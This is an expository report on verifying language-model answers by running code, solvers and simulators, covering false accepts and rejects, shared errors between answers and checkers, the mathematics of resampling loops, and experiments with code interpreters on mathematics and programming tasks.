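# Checking language-model answers by running code and simulations: what it catches, what it misses and what it costs

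## How an answer is checked by running something

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If asked a question with a definite answer (a probability, the temperature of a city in 2040, whether a line of code can crash), it will usually give an answer, and a wrong one reads as smoothly as a right one. One way to tell them apart is to run a program that answers the same question, written by a person or by the model itself, and compare the two results. If they disagree, the model tries again.

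A *candidate answer* is an answer that nobody has checked yet. An *execution check* tests it by running code, a solver or a simulator outside the language model and comparing the results. In this report, a *simulator* is any program that computes how a described system behaves, from a ten-line script that rolls dice to a climate model.

In *Solving Probability and Statistics Problems by Program Synthesis*, Tang, Ke and colleagues (2021) gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, a small puzzle that shows the whole procedure. A woman is pregnant with twin boys. One third of all twins are identical. Identical twins are equally likely to be two boys or two girls, while for fraternal twins all four combinations of sexes are equally likely. What is the probability that her twins are identical?

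The tempting answer is 1/3, the share among all twins. But identical twins turn out to be two boys half the time and fraternal twins only a quarter of the time, so the news that both are boys counts in favour of identical:

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4) = (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/6) = 1/2

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a model answers 1/3. That is the candidate answer.

The *translation step* comes next and turns the question from words into code, equations or simulator settings. A correct script draws a pair of twins, makes them identical with probability 1/3, assigns their sexes by the rules above, discards the pair unless both are boys, and repeats. The single line of code that discards pairs represents the words "twin boys" in the question. At the end, the script outputs the share of the remaining pairs that are identical.

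Translating a question can hide much of the work of answering it. Tang and colleagues rewrote their questions by hand before giving them to Codex. One original question describes a drawer of 50 coins, of which 10 land heads with probability 0.3, 30 with 0.5 and 10 with 0.7, and asks for the probability of having picked a 0.3 coin. The version given to Codex has 10 white coins and 40 black ones and asks for the probability of picking a white one. The rewritten questions stayed close to the originals on a numerical measure of text similarity (about 0.8 on average, where 1 means the same), but in this case whoever rewrote the question had already done most of the reasoning.

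When the program runs, about 200,000 of the 600,000 simulated pregnancies are identical twins, and about 100,000 of those are two boys. The other 400,000 are fraternal twins, and about 100,000 of those are also two boys. The script therefore prints a number close to 0.5.

Comparing the results needs a *tolerance*, because a random simulation rarely lands exactly on the true value. Tang and colleagues counted an output as correct if it fell within 1% of the known solution, which for the twins means between 0.495 and 0.505. The answer 1/3 is far outside that range and fails. The tolerance also has to suit the size of the run. Several of Codex's scripts ran only 10,000 trials. Simulating 10,000 pregnancies leaves about 3,300 pairs of boys, which gives a typical random error of about 0.009, so a correct script would miss the range more than half the time. A model that had answered 1/2 would then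 fail by chance. Such a failure of a right answer is called a *false reject*. With a million pregnancies, the random error drops below 0.001 and a correct script would almost never miss the range. A tolerance that is too wide leads to *false accepts*, which are wrong answers that pass.

Last, the loop either accepts the answer or has the model produce another, which is called *regeneration*. *Resampling* draws a new answer without showing the model what went wrong. *Repair* gives the model the error message or the mismatch ("the simulation gave 0.50") and asks for a revision. *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how code helps language models, distinguishes feedback that only marks an answer correct or incorrect from textual feedback that explains the result.

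*Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (Bamber and Wong, 2026) describes a loop that checks a model's answer by running it. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, receives a plain-language request to simulate a beam of electrons hitting a slab of silicon 2 mm thick and plot the energy they leave behind. It writes a settings file for TOPAS, an established particle simulator. A syntax checker returns any errors in the file to the model. Once the file passes, TOPAS runs it, and any crash is also reported to the model. A statistical test then compares the simulated energies with those from a reference simulation of the same set-up. The loop accepts the result if the test's p-value is above 0.01, meaning that the test finds no strong evidence of a difference. Otherwise, the model receives the p-value and tries again, up to five attempts.

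Of 50 runs, 21 passed and 5 failed the comparison. The other 24 failed without producing a comparison result. In 16 of these, the model filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), typically after repeatedly looking things up in the documentation. Another 4 never got past syntax or runtime errors, and 4 completed the simulation but recorded no comparison, usually because the model could not find the reference file.

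The comparison was sensitive enough to reject one simulation whose energies had the right average and a spread only about 2% off. The syntax checker does not check the physics, so it would presumably accept a well-formed file that described the wrong thickness of silicon. Catching that kind of error required a *reference answer*, one known to be right independently of the model. Bamber and Wong had one because they were testing the method, but someone with a new question usually doesn't.

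### Three uses of execution

People say "the model used code" about three quite different arrangements, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

**Running code to get the answer.** In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write a program, ran it in a Python interpreter (the software that executes Python code), and took the printed output as the answer. The model therefore didn't have to do the arithmetic. On grade-school problems with one number swapped for a much larger one, Codex solved 23.1% when it reasoned in words and 61.2% when it wrote programs. But this method produces only one result, so there is nothing to compare it with. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an interpreter will execute a wrong program exactly as written. Tang and colleagues also used the output of Codex's script as the candidate answer,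 which they then scored against the textbook.

**Running code to check an answer already given.** The twins loop above is an example. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter...*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) produced this loop by adding one instruction, which told a version of GPT-4 that could run Python to verify its answer with code. The verification ends in True, False or Uncertain. If the result is True, the system returns the answer. If it is False, the model writes a new solution and verifies that. Uncertain means that the model found no good way to check the answer, but the system returns it anyway, so a count of "verified" answers may include some that were marked Uncertain.

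**Running a simulation before the model answers.** *Mind's Eye* (Liu et al., 2022) uses a model to turn a physics question into code, simulates the scene in the physics engine MuJoCo, and adds the outcome to the prompt before the language model answers. The simulation runs before there is an answer to compare with its result, so it cannot reveal a disagreement, and errors in the simulation carry over into the reply.

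The order of the steps matters more than the choice of tool. *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses simulators of climate, influenza and city traffic, and by design the model answers first. The model writes several answers to the same question. The system then splits them into single claims and runs the simulator with settings that the model extracted from the question. It labels each claim it checks as agreeing with the simulation, contradicting it or indeterminate. It rewrites contradicted claims to fit the simulation and then gives them full confidence. It has no way to handle cases where the model was right and the simulation was wrong.

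To save effort, the system checks only claims that have weak support from the sampled answers and that another model judges the simulator can test. But in the twins example, if all the sampled answers were 1/3, the claim would look well supported and might never reach the simulator.

### Kinds of checker, and who writes them

| Checker | What it does | What the model typically supplies |
|---|---|---|
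| Interpreter | Executes a program | The whole program |
| Test suite | Feeds chosen inputs to a program and compares the outputs with expected ones | The program, sometimes the tests too |
| Constraint solver | Looks for values that meet every stated condition, or shows that there are none | The conditions, in formal notation |
| Monte Carlo script | Repeats a random experiment many times and counts the outcomes | The whole script |
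| Physics engine | Moves simulated bodies forward in time under the laws of motion | A description of the scene |
| Equation solver | Solves equations exactly or numerically | The equations |

The twins script uses Monte Carlo simulation. *Monte Carlo simulations as a route to compute probabilities* (Swaminathan, 2021) demonstrates this technique on school and undergraduate problems, including some with no easy exact solution. For other questions in Tang and colleagues' collection, the code uses an equation solver. In one, the task is to find the constant that makes a probability density add up to 1, and Codex is prompted to integrate the density, set the result equal to 1 and solve.

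The right-hand column matters for how far a check can be trusted. When the check uses a physics engine or Xu and colleagues' influenza simulator, experts have already built the simulator and the language model only fills in the settings. The simulator may still contain a mistake, but there is no particular reason for it to resemble the language model's own. The check can also fail because the settings are wrong or the simulator doesn't cover the claim. The climate tool, for instance, takes in four gases and aerosols and returns surface temperature, so it can't check a claim about rainfall.

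When a model writes both an answer and the program that checks it, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. *ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by having the model write the checking program without referring to its answer. For mathematics, the program works backwards from the proposed answer. Suppose a book costs $19.50 after a 25% discount and the model has to find the original price. The program takes the model's proposed price, subtracts 25% and checks whether the result is $19.50. Because this calculation differs from the one that produced the answer, an error in one need not recur in the other, but a misreading of the question can still affect both.

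Checkers written this way can also reject good answers round after round, so Song and colleagues let the model revise the checker along with the answer. When they switched that off for GPT-3.5, the average number of correction rounds rose from 0.88 to 1.06. By default, the model doesn't run its checking program but reads it and works out in text what it would do. Running the program in Python is optional, and only that version is an execution check in the full sense. According to *SolidCoder* (2026), a code-writing method built on real runs, models become unreliable at working out what a program would do once the problem is complex enough.

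A checker written independently of the answer can still miss errors if its author lacks the facts. In six programming tasks from *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), such as reading internet addresses, an outside standard or a widely used library defines the correct behaviour. When a model wrote tests from a brief description, they missed the same 14 bugs no matter how many sets of tests the researchers generated, because the description left out the rules those bugs broke, such as how to handle a leading zero. When the model had the full specification, one set of tests caught every bug. Model-written checkers therefore need checking too. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, grades such checkers on whether they accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones, and on how thoroughly they exercise the code.

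### What a mismatch shows, and what a match shows

In the twins example, the model answers 1/3, the script prints 0.50, and the loop reports a mismatch. The formula shows that the model's answer is wrong, but without it we would know only that the two numbers differ. The table shows what happens to both answers when something goes wrong in the check.

| Checking program | Result | Answer 1/3 | Answer 1/2 |
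|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | Fails | Passes |
| Translation fault: keeps all twins, not just pairs of boys | 0.33 | Passes (false accept) | Fails (false reject) |
| Translation fault: keeps pairs with at least one boy | 0.25 | Fails | Fails (false reject) |
| Simulator fault: reuses a random number, so fraternal twins always share a sex | 0.33 | Passes (false accept) | Fails (false reject) |
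| Codex's program, from Tang and colleagues | 0.50 | Fails | Passes |

The three faulty programs in the middle all finish without an error message and print a believable number, which makes each a *silent failure*. The one that keeps all twins is especially troublesome, because overlooking the boys is also how a model would arrive at 1/3. A mistake that appears in both the answer and the check is a *shared error*, and it makes the two agree. Repair does damage in these cases, because a model that had correctly answered 1/2 might well change its answer after receiving the message "the simulation gave 0.33".

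The bottom row is a real case. Codex's program printed 0.5, the right number, but Tang and colleagues read the code and found three mistakes: it calculated the chance of *fraternal* twins, assumed that the two kinds are equally common, and ignored the information that both babies are boys. If the program had been used to check other people's answers, it would still have correctly accepted 1/2 and rejected 1/3.

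Changing the share of twins who are identical exposes the error. If that share is p, the correct answer is 2p/(1 + p). When p is one quarter instead of one third, the answer is 0.4, but a program that gives the two kinds equal odds still prints 0.5. Much larger programs can have the same weakness. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) warn that a model-written simulator of a system such as a factory or a pharmacy can reproduce the recorded past and still give wrong answers about what would happen under a different policy.

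Tang and colleagues dealt with this by inspecting the logic of every program, which is sound but slow and doesn't always settle whether the method is right. In another of their questions, Alice arrives at a random moment between noon and one o'clock, and the task is to find the chance that she comes before 12:30. Codex's program computes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) and prints 0.5. The two 0.5s in the sum may stand for the half-hours before and after 12:30, which would make the method correct, or they may stand for nothing, and the output would be the same in both cases.

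A check can also test the model's reasoning instead of its final answer. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a method that converts a model's explanation of code into formal statements and uses verification tools to test the steps. The method confirmed the reasoning in 13 of 20 cases about uninitialised variables, and it caught 6 of 8 wrong judgments about whether two programs do the same thing. These samples are small, and converting the explanation into formal statements adds a step that can go wrong.

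## What theory says a check can achieve

Suppose a loop resamples until a candidate passes the check. How well this works depends on p, the chance that a candidate is right; a, the chance that a wrong candidate passes (the false-accept rate); and r, the chance that a right candidate fails (the false-reject rate). Assume for now that the draws are independent.

Take 1,000 candidates with p = 0.6, and a check with a = 0.2 and r = 0.05. Of the 600 right candidates, 570 pass. Of the 400 wrong ones, 80 pass. That makes 650 passes, of which 570, or 88%, are right. In general:

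share of accepted answers that are right = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

The bottom of this fraction is the chance that any one candidate passes, which here is 0.65. The expected number of draws until one passes is therefore

1 / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

or about 1.5 in this case.

On harder questions, where p = 0.1, the same check passes 95 right answers and 180 wrong ones out of 1,000 candidates. The loop draws an average of 3.6 candidates to accept one, and only 35% of the answers it accepts are right. The check's error rates are the same as before, but far more of the candidates are wrong. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − r)/a, or 4.75, so an answer that starts at odds of 1 to 9 is still more likely to be wrong than right.

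### What more draws can and cannot do

When draws are independent, a longer search doesn't make the accepted answer more reliable. For the loop to accept any answer on draw k, right or wrong, the first k − 1 candidates must fail. Those failures multiply the chances of accepting a right answer and a wrong one by the same factor, so they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right. An answer that passes on the fiftieth draw is therefore as trustworthy as one that passes on the first. Resampling can produce an answer where there was none, but only a better check or a better model makes accepted answers more reliable. If a, the chance that a wrong answer passes, falls from 0.2 to 0.02 while p, the chance that a candidate is right, stays at 0.1, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 35% to 84%, though the loop then needs almost 9 draws on average.

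*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applies this to cheap, weak models. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's answers that pass the check, the weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy, even with unlimited draws.

They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks with only a handful of tests per task. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, had added many more tests to both, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the added ones counted as a false accept. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program dropped the decimals from the numbers it returned, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

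Weaker models had a smaller share of correct programs among those that passed, and some models' ceilings were below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code. They may be right, but part of the pattern follows from the formula alone, because a lower p gives a lower share even if every wrong program is equally likely to pass.

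In practice, later draws are actually worse than earlier ones, because questions differ in difficulty. The easy ones pass quickly and leave the loop. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues put 58% of tasks in an easy group, where the model was right 87% of the time, and 42% in a hard group, where it was right 13% of the time. The original tests let through 25% of wrong programs and rejected no right ones. Putting those values into the formula gives the following, with the middle three columns as percentages of all tasks:

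| Draw | Tasks still open | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right at this draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the third draw already loses more than it gains, even when computing is free. In the measured results, when a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four language models compared. At ten times as much harm, under the theoretical model, it is best not to use most of the language models at all. Code Llama's false accepts rose only slowly with more draws, so it can be worth drawing many more answers from it when errors do little harm.

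*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a much more optimistic picture of repeated sampling because it mostly measures *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of many samples is right. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 samples will include a right answer 63% of the time, and that figure approaches 100% with more samples. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000.

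But someone still has to pick out the correct answer. When Brown and colleagues chose by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, their best result rose from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. An execution check can close much of the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it, if it rarely accepts wrong answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, 250 attempts raised the share solved from 15.9% to 56%. An issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests, so the 56% includes any wrong fixes that passed.

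### How often tests accept wrong programs

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from which a false-accept rate can be calculated. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and each program first had to pass three basic tests. Of the programs, 40.8% failed the basic tests, 19.0% passed them but failed later tests, and 40.2% passed every test. The three basic tests therefore accepted 19.0 of every 59.8 wrong programs, or 32%, which is not far from the 25% for HumanEval's original tests.

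More tests let fewer faulty programs through, but rare faults can survive many tests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI coding agents made 69 attempts to write a program from the same specification. Each program had to get 200 random cases right. Four ran but gave a wrong output, and 48 passed. A million further cases then exposed faults in 21 of those 48, so the first 200 cases had missed 21 of the 25 programs known to run and contain a fault. Most of the 21 failed on only a few hundred inputs in a million, and a program that fails on 400 in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Such a program is good enough for many purposes, but passing the tests does not establish that it is correct.

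Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 contest problems through the problems' own tests, and for 35 problems at least one correct solution failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. Others used inputs that the problem ruled out. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that gave different results when run again on the same code. Such inconsistent tests are a particular hazard for resampling, since a loop that tries 250 times gives wrong programs many chances to pass by luck.

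### When the answer and the check go wrong together

When a model writes both the answer and the program that checks it, the false-accept rate depends on whether the two contain the same mistakes, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the check.

Suppose two results are each right 60% of the time, independently. If wrong results are scattered over many possible values, two wrong results will almost never match, and nearly every match will be between right answers. But if two wrong results match 60% of the time, the false-accept rate is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and only 79% of matches are right. That percentage is even lower if both results also tend to be wrong on the same questions.

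Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that a checker's errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a study of checkers used in training language models, lists four mathematical treatments of unreliable checkers, all of which make this assumption.

Software engineers ran into the problem of shared mistakes long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and the system runs all of them and takes a majority vote, in the hope that different teams make different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, without communicating with one another. On a million random inputs, multiple programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures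 had been independent.

The coding agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment worked from the same specification, and the result was similar. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault was in a condition that tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), which lie almost in a line, a circle of radius 1 is enough, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. If one of these programs were used to check another, they would agree on the wrong answer.

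Using different programming languages did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting reduced average failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each.

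Nogueira and colleagues measured how often pairs of programs failed the same tests. If two programs each fail 3 tests out of 10, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. The overlap was significantly greater than chance in about 66% of pairs, and in about 72% for edge cases such as the largest allowed input. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Part of the overlap may arise because some tests are harder than others, but it still makes the second program less useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

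The same thing happens when models answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), pairs of models on one of the leaderboards used in the 2025 paper chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both erred. The questions are largely multiple-choice, which raises the rate of agreement. With three wrong options, random guessing would produce the same wrong answer 33% of the time.

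*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%. A vote among 15 models in that study was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used three leading models to judge whether work met written requirements, and the models' sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Many errors came from how strictly a model read a requirement, which varies between models. So a second model may be more likely to catch the first model's unusual reading of a requirement than a misconception that many models share. Using a second model is probably still better than asking the same model twice. In *Verification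 Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even in a new conversation that hid where the answer came from.

### What disagreement proves

Shared errors make agreement weak evidence, but disagreement remains strong evidence. If a question has one right answer and two programs give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound. Draw two programs for the same task from the same model and run them on a random input. They can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, and each of those has probability E, the model's error rate on that task. So

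chance of disagreement ≤ 2E

If two programs disagree 30% of the time, we can infer that their average error rate is at least 15% without knowing the right answers.

Valentin and colleagues tested this with 16 models, drawing 10 programs per task and running them on 1,000 generated inputs. Of the tasks where the programs made errors, disagreement between programs revealed 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. For GPT-4o, two programs per task caught 33% to 40% of such tasks, and 50 programs caught about 82%, at roughly five times the cost of 10. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's output more varied, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%.

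The bound sets a minimum error rate but no maximum, since a model that writes the same wrong program every time never disagrees with itself and has an error rate of 100%. Agreement is still a reason for more confidence. On tasks where all the sampled programs agreed, the average error rate was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

Disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong. And the guarantee of no false alarms holds only if there is a single right output. The contest problems that accept several outputs don't meet that condition. Neither do random simulations, so their results have to be compared within a tolerance.

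### How many runs a random simulation needs

For a random simulation, the size of the expected difference is easy to calculate. If an event has probability p (now the probability being simulated, no longer the chance that a candidate is right), then the share of n independent runs in which it happens has a typical random error, or *standard error*, of √(p(1 − p)/n). Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024), a set of course notes, derives this and turns it round to give the number of runs needed for a chosen standard error. If two values lie a distance d apart and that distance should equal two standard errors, then

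n ≈ 4p(1 − p)/d²

The rule gives 250,000 runs for telling 0.500 from 0.502, where d is 0.002, but only 36 for telling 1/2 from 1/3, as in the twins puzzle. These figures include only runs that count towards the result, so a script that discards two thirds of its trials needs three times as many. Because d is squared, each extra decimal place requires 100 times as many runs.

Accepting any answer within two standard errors of the simulated value is a fairly lenient test. Suppose the true value is 0.500 and the candidate answer is 0.502. With 250,000 runs, the loop will reject a right answer about 5% of the time, but it will accept 0.502 about half the time, because it does so whenever the simulated value is 0.500 or higher. With a million runs and the tolerance narrowed to match, it will accept 0.502 about 2% of the time.

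Rarer events need more runs. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% of its value takes roughly a million runs. More runs are also needed when they depend on each other. The notes give a correction factor for this, and if it is 10, then 250,000 runs are equivalent to only 25,000 independent ones. If the script contains a mistake, more runs only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise.

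### How long a loop should take

The formula at the start gives the expected length of a loop with a single check. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a model working with a *formal verifier*, a tool that tries to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The paper divides the work into four stages: the model writes code, the code has to compile, the system finds *invariants* (statements that stay true each time a program loop repeats), and a solver attempts the proof.

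Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. After a success the process moves on to the next stage, and after a failure it tries the same stage again. A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so four take 4/δ. With δ = 0.5 that means 8 attempts, and with δ = 0.3 about 13. As long as δ is above zero, the process finishes eventually with probability 1. (Elsewhere the paper gives the average as (4 − 3δ)/δ, which can't be right for this process: with δ = 1 it would complete four stages in one attempt.)

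The arithmetic is sound, but its assumptions are doubtful. One is that retries are *memoryless*, meaning that earlier failures don't affect the next attempt. Real models often repeat a mistake, and the record of failed attempts can fill the context window, which ended 16 of Bamber and Wong's 50 detector runs. Another assumption is that the process never goes back a stage. But if the solver can't prove the program correct because the code is wrong, retrying the proof won't help, and the model has to rewrite the code.

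Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift in practice, and they propose monitoring it and resetting the context when it falls. Their 90,000 trials don't test whether the theorem's assumptions hold, because they involved no language model. The simulation drew the number of attempts at each stage from the distribution that the theorem assumes, so the close match to 4/δ confirms only that the simulation was programmed correctly.

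Another problem is that δ differs between tasks. The paper's typical values, 0.36 to 0.88, come from other studies and are averages over many problems. Suppose half of all tasks have δ = 0.9 and half have δ = 0.1. The average number of attempts is then about 22, because the hard tasks take 40 each, but the average δ of 0.5 would suggest only 8. If the model can't do a task, δ is zero and the loop never ends, so the loop still needs a limit on attempts.

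## Experiments with code execution in mathematics and logic

Researchers can measure what code execution adds by giving a model the same questions with and without an interpreter. In the earliest such experiments, the interpreter did little more than arithmetic, and how much it helped depended on how hard the arithmetic was.

### Moving the arithmetic into a program

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Codex solved 65.6% of them when it reasoned in words, and 72.0% when Gao and colleagues had it write programs and ran them. About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers between 0 and 8, so the arithmetic is rarely difficult for a model. On the large-number version of these problems, described earlier, the gain was 38 percentage points instead of 6. In 16 of the 25 questions the researchers examined, Codex's written reasoning was nearly identical with small and large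 numbers, so it still set up the calculations correctly but could no longer do them accurately.

Programs still scored about 11 points lower on the large-number version, even though Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. The extra failures must therefore come from the programs or from the altered questions.

Programs also helped with counting. On questions that list a mixture of objects and ask how many are of one kind, Codex's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 96.7%. When asked how many vegetables are in a list of furniture and food, Codex decides which items are vegetables (potatoes, cauliflower, lettuce, cabbage and onions) and writes their quantities into a program, and Python adds them up.

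*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea on five sets of mathematical word problems and three sets of questions about finance. The programs, mostly written by Codex, scored about 12% higher on average than reasoning in words.

Some of this gain is available without running code. When Gao and colleagues drew 40 answers per question and took the most common one, reasoning in words reached 78.0% on GSM8K, compared with 72.0% for a single program. Programs with voting reached 80.4%, so execution added only 2.4 points when both methods used voting. Arithmetic mistakes tend to produce many different wrong answers, so voting probably removes many of the errors that an interpreter would. However, voting requires generating 40 answers per question instead of one.

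### The comparison with newer models

Codex wrote programs because its prompt contained examples of them. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes how developers have since trained models to decide when to run code, most recently through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems, selected because code helps to solve them but is not enough on its own. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

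| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 |

Only o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 gained a lot. GPT-5 gained a little, and the differences for the other four models are small enough to be due to chance. All these models are more than a year old, and the gains vary so much between them that we can't reliably predict the gain for a newer model.

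In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found a larger relative gain on 121 olympiad-style problems that ask for a mathematical object with stated properties. Most of the models they tested with code roughly doubled their accuracy when they could run Python up to four times per problem, at about five times the cost. But their accuracy was low to begin with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 5% to 17%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 13% to 20%. Without code, o3-mini, a *reasoning model* (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), solved 60.5%. GPT-5 later reached 82.0%, after the team had revised a few of the problems. On this kind of problem, better reasoning has improved accuracy far more than the ability to run code.

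### Which mistakes an interpreter removes

Reasoning models may now be good enough to work out what a program does without running it. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave four of these models 427 short Python programs, each with 12 inputs, and asked them to predict the output of every run. The researchers ran the programs to get the reference answers.

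Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input. The models failed about twice as often on edge cases, such as empty or extremely long inputs, as on ordinary ones. The researchers read the models' reasoning and sorted the failures into nine types. The counts below combine all four models' mistakes on valid inputs.

| Type of mistake | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 | 670 |
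| Indexing | Thinks a loop from −11 down to 0 will run, though 0 is higher | 127 |
| Misreported result | Works out "aaayyyaba" correctly, then writes "aaayyyaab" | 116 |
| Skipped statement | Leaves out updates inside a loop | 113 |
| Unchecked fact | Takes 2639 for a prime (it is 7 × 13 × 29) | 99 |
| Misread input | Gets the length of the input wrong | 97 |
| Control flow | Judges an "if" condition true when it is false | 89 |
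| Built-in function | Gives the wrong result for a standard hashing function | 55 |
| Invention | Reports a timeout for a program that would finish | 34 |

Almost half of the mistakes were in computation, which is what an interpreter does best. To see how many a tool could fix, Abdollahi and colleagues took 439 of these failures and found the step where each calculation went wrong. They wrote the correct calculation in Python by hand, ran it, and gave the model the result along with the correct part of its earlier reasoning. When the model finished the problems from there, 181 errors remained, a reduction of 58%.

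The 58% is the share of computation errors that models recovered from when people supplied one correct intermediate result and the model had to do the rest. It doesn't measure how many computation errors execution can catch, because running the whole program would have given the right output every time. That is how the researchers obtained their reference answers. Some models didn't use the supplied result properly in their reasoning, some made another mistake further on, and some introduced new mistakes. The models also didn't have to notice that anything was wrong, since the researchers had already found the faulty step.

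The results are also a reason not to run only the programs that look difficult. The programs that models got wrong had fewer branches than the ones they got right, averaging 2.8 against 4.1 on a standard measure of the number of paths through the code.

### Models that predict their own test results

Running code may require the right software and a safe place to run it, and some jobs take hours. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to predict what a program will print, first using step-by-step descriptions of real runs and then reinforcement learning. The trained model writes a program, predicts its output on the example tests in the question, and then submits or revises the program.

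They tried this with CWM, a code model from Meta, on two sets of programming-contest problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that the submitted program solved. The first row is for a version of CWM trained only to solve such problems, and the other two rows are for a version also trained to predict outputs.

| Feedback before submitting | DMC | LCB-IO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 61.0 |
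| The model's own predictions | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Real test results | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Predictions gave about half the benefit of real execution. They are weakest on heavy computation, such as multiplying large numbers, which fits the pattern Abdollahi and colleagues found.

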